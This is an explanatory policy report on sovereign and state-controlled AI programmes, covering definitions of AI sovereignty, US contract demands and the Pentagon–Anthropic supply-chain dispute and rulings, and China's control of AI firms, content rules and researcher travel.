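# Sovereign and state-controlled AI programmes: what states demand, what they keep secret, and who can check them

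## What are sovereign and state-controlled AI programmes?

Sovereign AI is artificial intelligence that a state can build, run or control without another state's permission. A state-controlled AI programme is one whose aims, users, staff or release a government can decide, whether or not it owns the developer. The two often go together, but not always. For example, a country can run a freely published model on its own computers and let its universities and firms use it as they please. A government can also decide how its armed forces' AI works while buying the models from private companies.

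Few states have the means to make advanced AI. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, estimates that the United States has 75% of the world's AI computing power and China has 15%. Other governments must decide how much to rely on American and Chinese suppliers, while the US and Chinese governments depend on companies they mostly do not own. Many governments now fund, buy, license or direct AI work for security or national independence, and keep part of it secret. How much an outsider can check depends on what kind of control the government has and what it hides.

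### Why "sovereign" has no single meaning

People disagree about how much independence "sovereign" requires. In *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026), researchers at Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) distinguish a hard version, in which every component of a country's AI is domestic, from a soft one, in which a government accepts foreign components but keeps some strategic control and regulatory leverage over them. They consider the hard version too costly for most countries and warn that the soft one may create a false sense of security, because vendors also keep leverage. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues go further in *Is AI sovereignty possible?* (2026), concluding that almost no country could produce the whole chain itself, from minerals and energy to chips, data and models. CSET calls what countries actually have "partial sovereignty".

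Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, propose measuring a nation's degree of sovereignty by dividing the computing power it draws from sovereign sources by all the computing power it uses for AI. A country that gets two units in ten from sovereign sources would score 0.2. They present the measure as notional, and using it requires first settling the hard question of which computers count as sovereign. Location, ownership, legal authority and freedom to change course can each give a different answer.

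A data centre's location is a poor guide to who runs it, though governments often point to sites on their own soil. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) catalogued 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States, announced up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but those projects made up 48% of the total investment. Among projects with a reported AI use, the American share of investment was 56%. These figures are rough because the researchers used investment as a stand-in for computing power and could not identify an operator for about half of the projects. Any American companies among the unknown operators would raise the share, while the many Chinese projects missing from public records would lower it.

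The operator's nationality matters because states claim authority over their own companies abroad as well as over their own territory. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities compel companies headquartered in the United States to hand over data they store in other countries. A data centre in Toronto with an American operator can therefore fall under both Canadian and American law. Chatham House, a London policy institute, describes growing worry about the Act, even among American allies.

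A state can have a legal claim to AI infrastructure without controlling it. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) distinguishes legal sovereignty, meaning jurisdiction and formal ownership, from operational sovereignty, meaning the practical ability to see and direct what the computers, networks and power supply are doing. A state can also make rules for AI that it does not own. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) contains a proposal for Australia under which any AI agent, foreign or domestic, would have to register before acting in the country.

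Tran (2026), in *Who Can Change Course?*, adds the test of whether an institution could still switch, modify or abandon a system after committing to it. Tran calls the remaining freedom to do so "retained option value". Leaving a cloud provider, for example, may mean rewriting applications, moving large datasets, replacing identity and monitoring services and retraining staff. A government may have full legal jurisdiction over a service but no practical way to leave the provider without interrupting that service. A domestic supplier is not necessarily easier to leave than a foreign one. Tran gives more weight to a tested migration or a funded continuity plan than to a contractual right to terminate.

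Commercial interests make the word's meaning even less clear. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) applies four older meanings of sovereignty to AI: control over what crosses a border, effective authority at home, exclusion of outside powers, and recognition by other states. South Korea's concern was partly about outside powers. OpenAI's GPT-4 had described the ownership of the Dokdo islands as disputed between Korea and Japan, contrary to the Korean government's position, and this spurred Korean work on domestic models. Companies now sell "sovereign" data centres, clouds and models to governments with any of these concerns, and Yew and colleagues fear that the sellers will end up defining the term. The United Arab Emirates' sovereign cloud, an example in *Sovereign AI* (2025), relies on a partnership with Microsoft and the Emirati company Core42.

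### How a state can control AI

A government does not have to own a developer to control its work. It can act in five capacities:

- As owner, Saudi Arabia holds the AI company HUMAIN through its Public Investment Fund, according to Chatham House.
- As funder, the British government launched a £500 million Sovereign AI Fund in April 2026 to invest in domestic firms, as Raconteur reported in *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*
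- As customer, the US Department of War reached agreements with eight AI companies in May 2026 to put their systems on its classified networks, which the White House described in *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).
- As licensor, China operates what CSET calls an "algorithm registration regime".
- As commander, President Trump ordered the Secretary of Energy to develop AI for national security missions in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).

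A government may hold several of these positions towards the same company, and each gives it a different kind of power. An owner can replace the management, whereas a customer can in principle only set terms and walk away. But a customer that is also a government has other means. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) describes a dispute in which the US government designated the AI developer Anthropic a supply chain risk in February 2026.

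### Security and independence as reasons

Governments justify their programmes in two main ways. The case for a security-led programme is mainly that it will bring military, intelligence or cyber advantage over rivals. Trump's memorandum is an example, with its stated aim of "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". Governments justify an independence-led programme mainly as a way to rely less on foreign models, chips or cloud services. Switzerland's Apertus, a fully open public model, is a fairly pure example. Chatham House says Apertus is meant to be easy to audit and usable in many languages while avoiding dependence on foreign commercial providers.

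Most programmes mix the two. On 2 December 2026 the British government announced the first contracts of a £180 million procurement scheme, in the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026). The defence company Arondite won a £3.1 million contract for software that lets the armed forces swap AI models from different suppliers without replacing the underlying systems. Doubleword won a £2 million contract to run openly published models for the government on British infrastructure. The scheme therefore funds both battlefield systems and cheaper public computing, and ministers describe both as sovereign.

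Independence is an aim even in the American memorandum, though unusually it is partly independence from domestic suppliers. Trump told agencies to ensure that no company or adversary could disable, degrade or secretly alter an AI system on which American forces depend. Chatham House also found governments citing economic growth, better public services, bargaining power between Washington and Beijing, and the protection of national values. It judged that only the United States and China seek to dominate the frontier, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

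### Open models, closed institutions

A developer can publish a model and reveal very little about the programme behind it. Model openness means publishing a model's code, data or weights, which are the numbers a computer needs to run the trained model. Institutional transparency means publishing who makes the decisions, the rules they follow, the test results and the costs. China is an example of the difference. CSET reports that Chinese developers hold nine of the top ten places for quality among open-source models, yet Tran found that public evidence in English covers Chinese AI finance and implementation unevenly. Sources in Chinese may fill some of the gaps.

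Open weights can even make secret use easier. Grogan argues that a government holding the weights can use a model without following the vendor's policies or the vendor knowing what the model is for.

### How classification works

Classification is a formal decision that only people with a security clearance and a need to know may see certain information. The basic US rules are in *Executive Order 13526* (2009). An authorised official may classify information only if it belongs to the government, was produced by or for it, or is under its control. The information must also fall within one of eight subject areas, and the official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could cause. The areas include weapons, intelligence methods and technology that relates to national security, so much government AI work can qualify. A June 2026 order created a classified process for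 testing models' cyber abilities, according to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

Officials set the classification level by the harm they expect from disclosure: Confidential for "damage" to national security, Secret for "serious damage" and Top Secret for "exceptionally grave damage". They may not classify information to conceal lawbreaking or error, to spare an agency embarrassment or to restrain competition. A safeguard against misuse depends on people who already have authorised access. They may challenge a classification they think is improper, and the agency must protect them from retribution.

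A clearance is an official finding that a person may be trusted with secrets up to a given level. To see any particular information at that level, they must also need it for their official duties, and whoever holds it is responsible for checking this before sharing it, according to a government briefing booklet hosted by The Black Vault, an online document archive.

Agencies divide their most sensitive information into compartments, and sometimes into compartments within those, each with its own list of approved people. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Special Security Program*, access to compartmented intelligence requires a Top Secret clearance, a need to know and a further approval. An engineer with a Top Secret clearance who tests a model's hacking skills may therefore have no right to learn which agency uses the model, or against whom. Compartments limit the harm from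 any one leak, but they also reduce the number of people who might notice a mistake. A Congressional Research Service brief hosted by the Federation of American Scientists records concern in Congress that over-classification keeps intelligence from people who need it for their work.

### Who can check a programme

Commanders, agency heads and their own testers are the first to check a programme. Under Trump's memorandum, for instance, agencies should end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. An agency head who grants an exception must report it in writing to two presidential assistants within 30 days. The assistants may catch a careless decision this way, but everyone who handles the report works for the president.

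External oversight comes from bodies in the same state but outside the chain of command, such as legislatures, courts, inspectors, independent experts and the press. Four days after Trump signed the memorandum, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, published *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), which accused the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. The group could read the main text but could not have examined the classified annex that Trump ordered for sensitive matters.

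Other states form a third level. A programme's international transparency is what they can reliably learn about it, whether from disclosure, inspection or their own observation. Governments do not wait for disclosure, and Trump's memorandum makes it a priority to collect and analyse intelligence on foreign AI. Public records are an uncertain substitute, since Richardson and colleagues found that some states deliberately underreport sensitive computing projects. Checks that work at one level do little for the others. For example, a foreign spy agency's findings do not help a national court, and rival governments learn nothing from a strict internal inspection if its results stay secret.

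### Five programmes compared

Governments can quickly move formal responsibility for AI from one department to another. In July 2026 the British government announced that it was breaking up its science and technology department. *Machinery of Government changes* lists AI strategy and the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, among the functions going to the Cabinet Office. A new AI Taskforce close to the prime minister now directs the strategy, according to *AI to power change at the heart of government*. In other countries, too, political leaders set the direction while companies do most of the building. The purposes below are the ones governments state, and they may differ from what the programmes do.

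| | Stated purpose | Who builds | Who decides | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Lasting AI advantage over adversaries | Private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind; agencies may also build their own | The president, through defence, intelligence and other agency heads | White House; CSET |
| China | Development and security together, including public safety and control over data | Companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu, with Chinese chips from Huawei and others | National authorities coordinate; provinces and cities also take part | Chatham House; CSET; Tran |
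| European Union | Trustworthy AI that reflects democratic values and Europe's languages | Companies such as Mistral, often with American chips; shared European model projects | EU institutions set common rules; member states carry out national strategies | Chatham House; CSET; Tran |
| United Kingdom | National security, better public services and growth | British start-ups, with some computing from foreign partners | The prime minister's AI Taskforce and the Cabinet Office | Cabinet Office; Chatham House; *AI to power change at the heart of government* |
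| Gulf states | UAE: an "AI-native" government by 2027; Saudi Arabia: global AI leadership by 2030 | UAE: local firms with OpenAI and Microsoft; Saudi Arabia: HUMAIN, with Huawei active in government cloud services | National governments, in the Saudi case partly through a state fund | *Sovereign AI*; Chatham House |

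## What does the United States government demand of the companies that supply its AI?

The US government controls military and intelligence AI mostly as a customer, setting its conditions through contracts, procurement law and presidential orders. Officials want to use models for any lawful purpose, without the risk that a supplier could switch them off. They also want models that can run in secure facilities, come from several competing suppliers, and are free of what they regard as ideological bias. Under a separate order of June 2026, they also seek early access to new models. Their insistence on any lawful use led to a court fight with the AI developer Anthropic. One federal court has ruled for the company and another for the government.

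### Use for any lawful purpose

AI companies usually attach a usage policy to their models, listing things customers agree not to do with them. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department to stop accepting such limits. Every contract through which the department buys AI services must now contain an "any lawful use" provision, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin's ruling in the Anthropic case. Under such a provision, the department may use a model for anything the law permits, and the supplier cannot add stricter rules of its own, such as a ban on a kind of surveillance that is legal.

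Hegseth's directive is an internal instruction to the officials who negotiate contracts. The clause binds a company only once the company signs, so in principle a supplier can refuse it and lose the sale.

### Continuity of service

In his memorandum of 5 June 2026, known as NSPM-11, President Trump demanded that no company or adversary be able to interfere with the AI on which American forces depend. The full text, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), requires agencies to secure this "through contractual clauses or other means". The rule covers any capability to prevent a system's use, to disable or degrade it, or to "materially modify" it without the government's knowledge and approval. The White House summary is looser because it omits preventing use and applies the words "without prior approval" to disabling and degrading as well.

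The test is what a supplier could do, regardless of what it intends. A company that kept remote control over a model running on a military network could fail even if it had never interfered with anything.

The memorandum backs this up by requiring agency heads to end contracts involving companies that repeatedly act against its policies. They "shall direct" termination as far as the law permits, even where the company is only a subcontractor. Officials may end a contract for default, meaning the company failed to meet its obligations, or for convenience, which requires no fault. An agency head may grant exceptions of up to a year for purposes such as urgent operations, testing or sharing threat intelligence.

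Restricting how the government uses a model is not in itself a listed ground for termination. An official trying to end a contract over a usage policy would have to argue that a written ban gives the supplier the capability to "prevent use", and that the company had repeatedly acted against the policy. That argument is open to doubt, because the company may have no technical way to enforce the ban.

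### Secure facilities and vetted staff

Companies that supply AI for classified work must meet security rules that are older than the AI boom. Before Anthropic could support classified projects, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency vetted it for 18 months and granted it a Top Secret facility clearance. In June 2025 officials approved its Claude models under FedRAMP, the federal scheme for certifying cloud services, at the highest levels for unclassified and controlled unclassified information. The Defense Department and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before anyone may use it in operations.

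In the White House memorandum, Trump gave officials 90 days to draw up a plan for more computing power, including high-security AI computing facilities and a range for testing national security systems. He also told agencies to form partnerships with "willing" companies to protect advanced models from theft and from malicious distillation, in which an outsider copies a model by training another one on its answers. The government may help these companies vet their staff, run joint attack exercises and secure their data centres. Staff vetting is therefore optional under the memorandum for a developer that does no classified work.

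The Energy Secretary is to carry out their share of the work through the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's programme for applying AI to science. The work may include private partners, but the memorandum sets no separate security or vetting terms for them.

### Several suppliers instead of one

Trump accused earlier administrations of fostering "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". He gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to change their procurement so that they can quickly adopt the most advanced models from multiple vendors. The Pentagon had already widened its choice in May through agreements with eight AI companies. Agencies may customise a model or develop their own where commercial products do not meet security or mission needs.

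Having several suppliers protects the government if one fails or withdraws, and it also weakens each supplier's bargaining position. In February 2026, Hegseth told Anthropic's executives that he had many other vendors to choose from, none of which had raised Anthropic's concerns.

### Limits on what models may say

In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order to stop federal agencies from using AI models with what the White House called "ideological biases or social agendas". NSPM-11 similarly bars national security agencies from developing or using American AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance.

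These rules are addressed to agencies, but they affect suppliers by limiting what agencies will buy. The rule on bias is one of the policies that the termination clause enforces, so a company could also lose its contracts over its models' output. NSPM-11 defines eleven terms, including "steerability" and "chain of command", but not "ideological bias", which leaves officials much room to decide which models are biased.

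### How the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon started to use Claude Gov, a version for national security work. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 the usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than the commercial one, and allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

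The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to remove every restriction. The company gave up most of them but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic also argued that AI makes kinds of surveillance possible that "existing law was not written to address". Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

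Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If Anthropic refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. Hegseth said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without its restrictions. The two threats contradicted each other by treating Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it, which Judge Lin later held against the government. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

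The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and similar users to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred all military contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", even business unrelated to defence. The formal papers followed on 3 March and relied on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. On 4 March he wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

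### What the courts decided

Parloff explains in the legal publication Lawfare that Hegseth had acted under two statutes. Anthropic filed challenges in two courts on 9 March. The California case contested Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and a designation under section 3252 of the law on the armed forces. Anthropic also asked the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, to review a separate designation under section 4713 of the law on public contracts. Congress added that section in the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

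On 26 March Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction, which stopped the government from carrying out the measures challenged in her court while the case continued. On 8 April three D.C. Circuit judges refused to suspend the other designation. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply during an armed conflict. That designation therefore still barred contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology.

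In her final decision on 27 August, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment's protection of speech by punishing the company for publicly criticising it, and the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process by acting without giving the company notice or a chance to respond. She also found that Hegseth had exceeded his powers under section 3252. She rejected Anthropic's argument that Trump had no authority to order the ban. Lin stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier by ordinary means.

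Lin's decision depended heavily on how the technology works. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, and that it cannot alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it. To change a deployed Claude model, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the department then tests and approves. The government did not rebut any of this, and it dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere during an operation. It argued instead that the company might hide something harmful in a future version. Lin answered that many software suppliers could try the same thing. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so Anthropic differed only in that officials no longer trusted it.

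The designation also bypassed checks that Congress and the department had set up. Hegseth had to explain to congressional committees which milder measures he had considered and why they would not work, but his six identical letters did not discuss this. The department's rules called for its intelligence under secretary to write a risk assessment, but Michael, who ran research and engineering, wrote it instead.

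On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the government in case No. 26-1049. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the department "had ample support" for finding that Claude posed a risk covered by the 2018 Act, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a case summary and docket, adds that the majority considered it part of Hegseth's job to weigh the risks of new technology. The majority found no breach of the Act or the Constitution.

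Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the Act's definition of a supply chain risk. According to the Clearinghouse's summary, she argued that Anthropic did meet the definition, but the summary almost certainly omits a "not", since that argument would have supported the majority. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that she had already sharply criticised Hegseth's decision at the hearing in May.

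### Why the two courts could disagree

Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin read this as aimed at covert acts such as planting malicious code, and saw no connection with a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. The 2018 Act instead covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or manipulate a product, so under it the government did not have to show that Anthropic was an adversary.

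The courts were also reviewing different acts. Lin's case covered a government-wide ban and a boycott by contractors, and the government conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority for the boycott. These measures were much broader than the supposed risk, which helped persuade her that their real aim was punishment. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the narrower exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain.

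Even so, the judges disagreed on some of the same questions. Anthropic made First and Fifth Amendment claims in both courts and won them in only one. Lin found no emergency that could excuse the government for acting without notice. But according to Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, the D.C. Circuit majority accepted that Hegseth could exclude the company immediately on urgent security grounds. At the May hearing, Katsas and Rao suggested that a model's unpredictability, together with the government's distrust of its maker, might be enough to justify the label. Lin reasoned that opacity, a weakness shared by all such models, could not justify singling out one company.

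Lin's reasoning is more convincing on the facts, because officials kept negotiating with a company they had just called an unacceptable threat. But those facts do not settle how much judges must defer to the Pentagon under the 2018 Act. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for using a dictionary to define key terms when Congress's words pointed to different threats.

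Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably grant it, having reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government had separately appealed against Lin's March injunction, but both sides asked for that appeal to be paused until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Unless a higher court intervenes, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own supply chain under the 2018 Act, while Lin's judgment stands against the wider ban and the boycott.

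### Should a supplier be able to limit lawful use?

The democratic argument for the Pentagon's position is that voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI) accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but argues that it cannot expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Amodei himself said that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

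Michael told the court that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of Anthropic's bans. If that is right, a commander under attack could have had to wait for the company's permission.

These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, and Anthropic had offered to make that switch easier. They are much weaker reasons for barring the company's other customers from dealing with it. They also depend on trusting the government to judge what is lawful. When the use of a model is classified, few outsiders can find out about it, let alone challenge it in court. A ban in the supplier's contract applies before any harm occurs, and it can cover uses that legislators have not yet considered. Such a ban was one of the few limits on classified AI that came from outside the government.

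In practice the limit was weak. Judge Lin found that Anthropic's policy was purely contractual, and that the company could not enforce it technically or directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. Claude Gov recorded risk scores for users' prompts, but Anthropic had no access to them. The company therefore had to rely on officials to keep their word, or on someone to tell it if they didn't.

Suppliers may conclude from Anthropic's experience that it is safer not to ask how the government uses their AI. An Anthropic executive once raised the use of Claude in a particular operation with a Pentagon software supplier. Anthropic did nothing to stop the use, and Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection to it. Michael still cited the episode as one reason for treating Anthropic as a threat.

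One company's limits also have little effect if its competitors will do the work. On the day Trump cut Anthropic off, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. Amodei told his staff that the "safety layer" reportedly agreed in that deal was "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge, since Anthropic had just lost the customer to OpenAI. Suppliers can relax their terms under pressure, as Anthropic did when it gave up most of its restrictions during the negotiations.

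Anthropic's refusal was more effective as publicity. It drew attention to two possible uses of AI that might otherwise have been negotiated privately, and the lawsuit put the department's whole file on the designation on the public record. Lin's ruling protects a supplier that speaks out, but it does not oblige the Pentagon to accept the supplier's terms. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. Anthropic estimated that the measures, if they took full effect, would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A smaller company might not survive a comparable loss, so it might never refuse.

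NSPM-11 is a poor substitute for an outside limit. It also replaced an earlier memorandum and its safeguards. Trump forbade unlawful surveillance in it and made commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance, but he also specified that it creates no rights anyone can enforce in court against the government. Congress could instead write restrictions on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons into law. They would then apply whichever company supplied the model, and elected representatives would have set them.

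## How does China control the companies and people that build its AI?

Most of China's AI developers are private, but the government directs them. It sets national targets, steers investment and decides which chatbots the public may use. Increasingly, it also decides which researchers may travel abroad. Chinese companies publish many of their models and some of their safety tests. Outsiders can learn much less about how the army, the police and the intelligence services use AI, and no independent body visibly checks them.

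### Targets, money and party organisations

In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In August 2025 it added targets for smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The State Council uses these plans to direct what ministries, provinces and state investors support, not to set quotas for individual companies. Companies that want subsidies or official customers adjust their work to fit.

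State investors set up a national AI industry fund of about 60 billion yuan in January 2025. Even a tiny stake can bring influence, as in 2021, when a state-backed investor bought 1% of ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary and gained a seat on its board.

Officials also limit whose money developers may take. In April 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, and other agencies told Moonshot AI, StepFun and ByteDance not to accept American capital without prior clearance, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* reported that officials in the home province of DeepSeek's parent company had begun screening potential investors before they could meet the company's managers.

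The Communist Party also has its own organisations inside companies. Its constitution requires one in any workplace with at least three full party members, and company law requires firms to accommodate it. In a state-owned company, the party committee takes part in major decisions. In a private company, its formal role is weaker, mainly promoting party policy and seeing that the firm obeys the law, but it still gives the party a channel into the company that bypasses the board. Outsiders cannot easily establish how often party organisations influence a laboratory's technical decisions.

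### Registration and content rules

China's Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in China. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice this requirement covers ordinary chatbots. Providers must also uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content such as calls to overthrow the socialist system.

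A technical standard of February 2024 turned these duties into tests. A developer needs at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, which range from subversion to discrimination and breaches of copyright. At least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The second set includes questions about China's political system and history, so a developer cannot pass by making its chatbot avoid politics altogether.

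The regulator had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025 and publishes lists of them. Each entry names the model and the company behind it but does not include test results. The rules do not cover systems that a ministry or army unit builds for its own use, so these need not be listed.

The regulator can still investigate companies after they register. In September 2026 it was investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed their users' prompts to Anthropic's Claude, according to a Gizmodo report cited in InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни* (2026).

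### Military access to civilian technology

Under a national strategy called military-civil fusion, the Chinese government encourages civilian companies and universities to work for the armed forces and share technology with them. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 also obliges organisations and citizens to support intelligence work, so a company's usage policy would do little to keep its AI from being used for that work.

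Some military demand is visible because the People's Liberation Army publishes some of its procurement notices. Reuters reported in October 2025 that army units had sought systems based on DeepSeek's models. The notices do not prove that DeepSeek cooperated, since anyone can download the models' weights and adapt them. The army is unlikely to advertise its most sensitive contracts.

### Passports, exit bans and travel approval

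China has long restricted foreign travel by nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives of state-owned companies. Since 2025 it has extended similar controls to private AI companies. Reporters learned about most of these cases from anonymous sources.

In March 2025, soon after the R1 model made DeepSeek famous, employees who worked on the company's models reportedly had to hand in their passports. NDTV, citing three unnamed sources, said the stated purpose was to prevent leaks of trade or state secrets. The Decoder said it was unclear whether the company or the authorities had imposed the rule. The Wall Street Journal reported that year that Chinese officials had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, but had not banned them from going.

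The next case involved Manus, an AI start-up that began in China, moved to Singapore and agreed to a $2 billion takeover by Meta. In March 2026 the planning agency summoned two of Manus's founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to Beijing. Officials questioned them about possible breaches of foreign investment rules, then told them they could not leave China. Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) attributes this account to the Financial Times, which cited three people with knowledge of the matter. In April the government ordered Meta to undo the purchase.

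On 26 May 2026 Bloomberg reported that government agencies were requiring some founders, researchers and executives at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before any trip abroad. Previously, some engineers only had to report their plans. The full story, in ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026), relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said officials choose people by their importance to the country and not only by seniority or employer. The industry ministry and both companies did not respond to questions, and nobody has published the number of people affected.

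Four months later, Bloomberg's sources described a wider rule. The spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now needed permission for even short trips, and officials planned to add more names over time, InternetUA reported. The rule is not a blanket ban, and it is unclear whether it applies to the families of everyone on the list, according to *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* (吳, 2026), on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk.

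Many outlets repeated Bloomberg's two reports without independently confirming them, and sometimes went further than Bloomberg had. The Next Web wrote that researchers at several companies had to hand over their passports to their employers, and that the affected group was growing to several thousand. Bloomberg's May story contains neither claim. The reported travel approvals are plausible because they fit the government's published rules on technology exports, but their scale is unknown.

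### What the new exit rules allow

The State Council regulation that 吳 describes as the legal basis for the wider controls took effect on 15 September 2026, but its text is narrower than those controls. Under Article 4, the commerce ministry and other central departments may stop a Chinese citizen from leaving the country if that person has broken export control or technology trade rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security, according to the translation in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026). Song and Guan (2026), of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, conclude that officials may not ban someone from leaving solely because of their job or employer, and that the regulation creates no new general system of exit approval. A researcher's spouse who has broken no rule seems to fall well outside the regulation.

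The regulation is harsh on the people it does cover. Other exit bans in the same article last from six months to three years, but the one for technology violations has no fixed limit. Officials must give the person written reasons and explain how to seek redress, unless this could affect national security or a criminal investigation. An engineer accused of leaking AI technology could easily fall under that exception and never learn the reasons for the ban.

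The internet regulator tried to calm public worry about the regulation by saying it targets illegal cross-border activity, not ordinary travellers (Associated Press, *China can block citizens from leaving over national security*, ABC News, 2026). By 6 November, Timewell (2026), a Japanese company that tracks export rules, had found no implementing rules and no reported use of the technology clause.

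A separate regulation on outbound investment has applied since 1 July. It restricts sending technical staff abroad, training people across borders and giving technical guidance to foreigners when these activities are connected with prohibited exports, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*. A company could therefore break the rules by sending an engineer to work abroad, even if it transferred no files.

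### The State Secrets Law

The State Secrets Law fits the reported travel approvals better. Anyone in a post that involves state secrets needs official permission to go abroad, and officials must refuse if they believe the trip would endanger national security or cause major losses to national interests. NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets* (2024), which compares the texts side by side, shows that this rule was already in the 2010 version. The revision that took effect in May 2024 added limits on travel after a person leaves such a post, during what the law calls a declassification period. Former staff also may not take certain jobs during this period.

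If officials have classed leading AI researchers as holding secret-related posts, they could require travel approval without any new law. The Next Web reported that employers justify the controls by citing researchers' access to possible state or commercial secrets. But no published document confirms such a classification, and it would not explain why a researcher's children need permission.

The law defines state secrets broadly. Science and technology is one of seven categories, and the last category covers any other matter that the national secrecy administration designates. Secrets are classified at three levels, as in the United States, and normally stay secret for up to 10, 20 or 30 years depending on the level. Agencies must review their secrets every year. The detailed lists of what counts as secret need only be published "within the relevant scope", so a researcher outside that scope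 may be unable to check whether a technique is listed.

The 2024 revision of China's state secrets law wrote the Communist Party's leadership of secrecy work into the law (National People's Congress, *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets*, 2024). Legislators approved the revision after two readings, although most Chinese laws go through three (Ross, *China Revised the State Secrets Law*, 2024).

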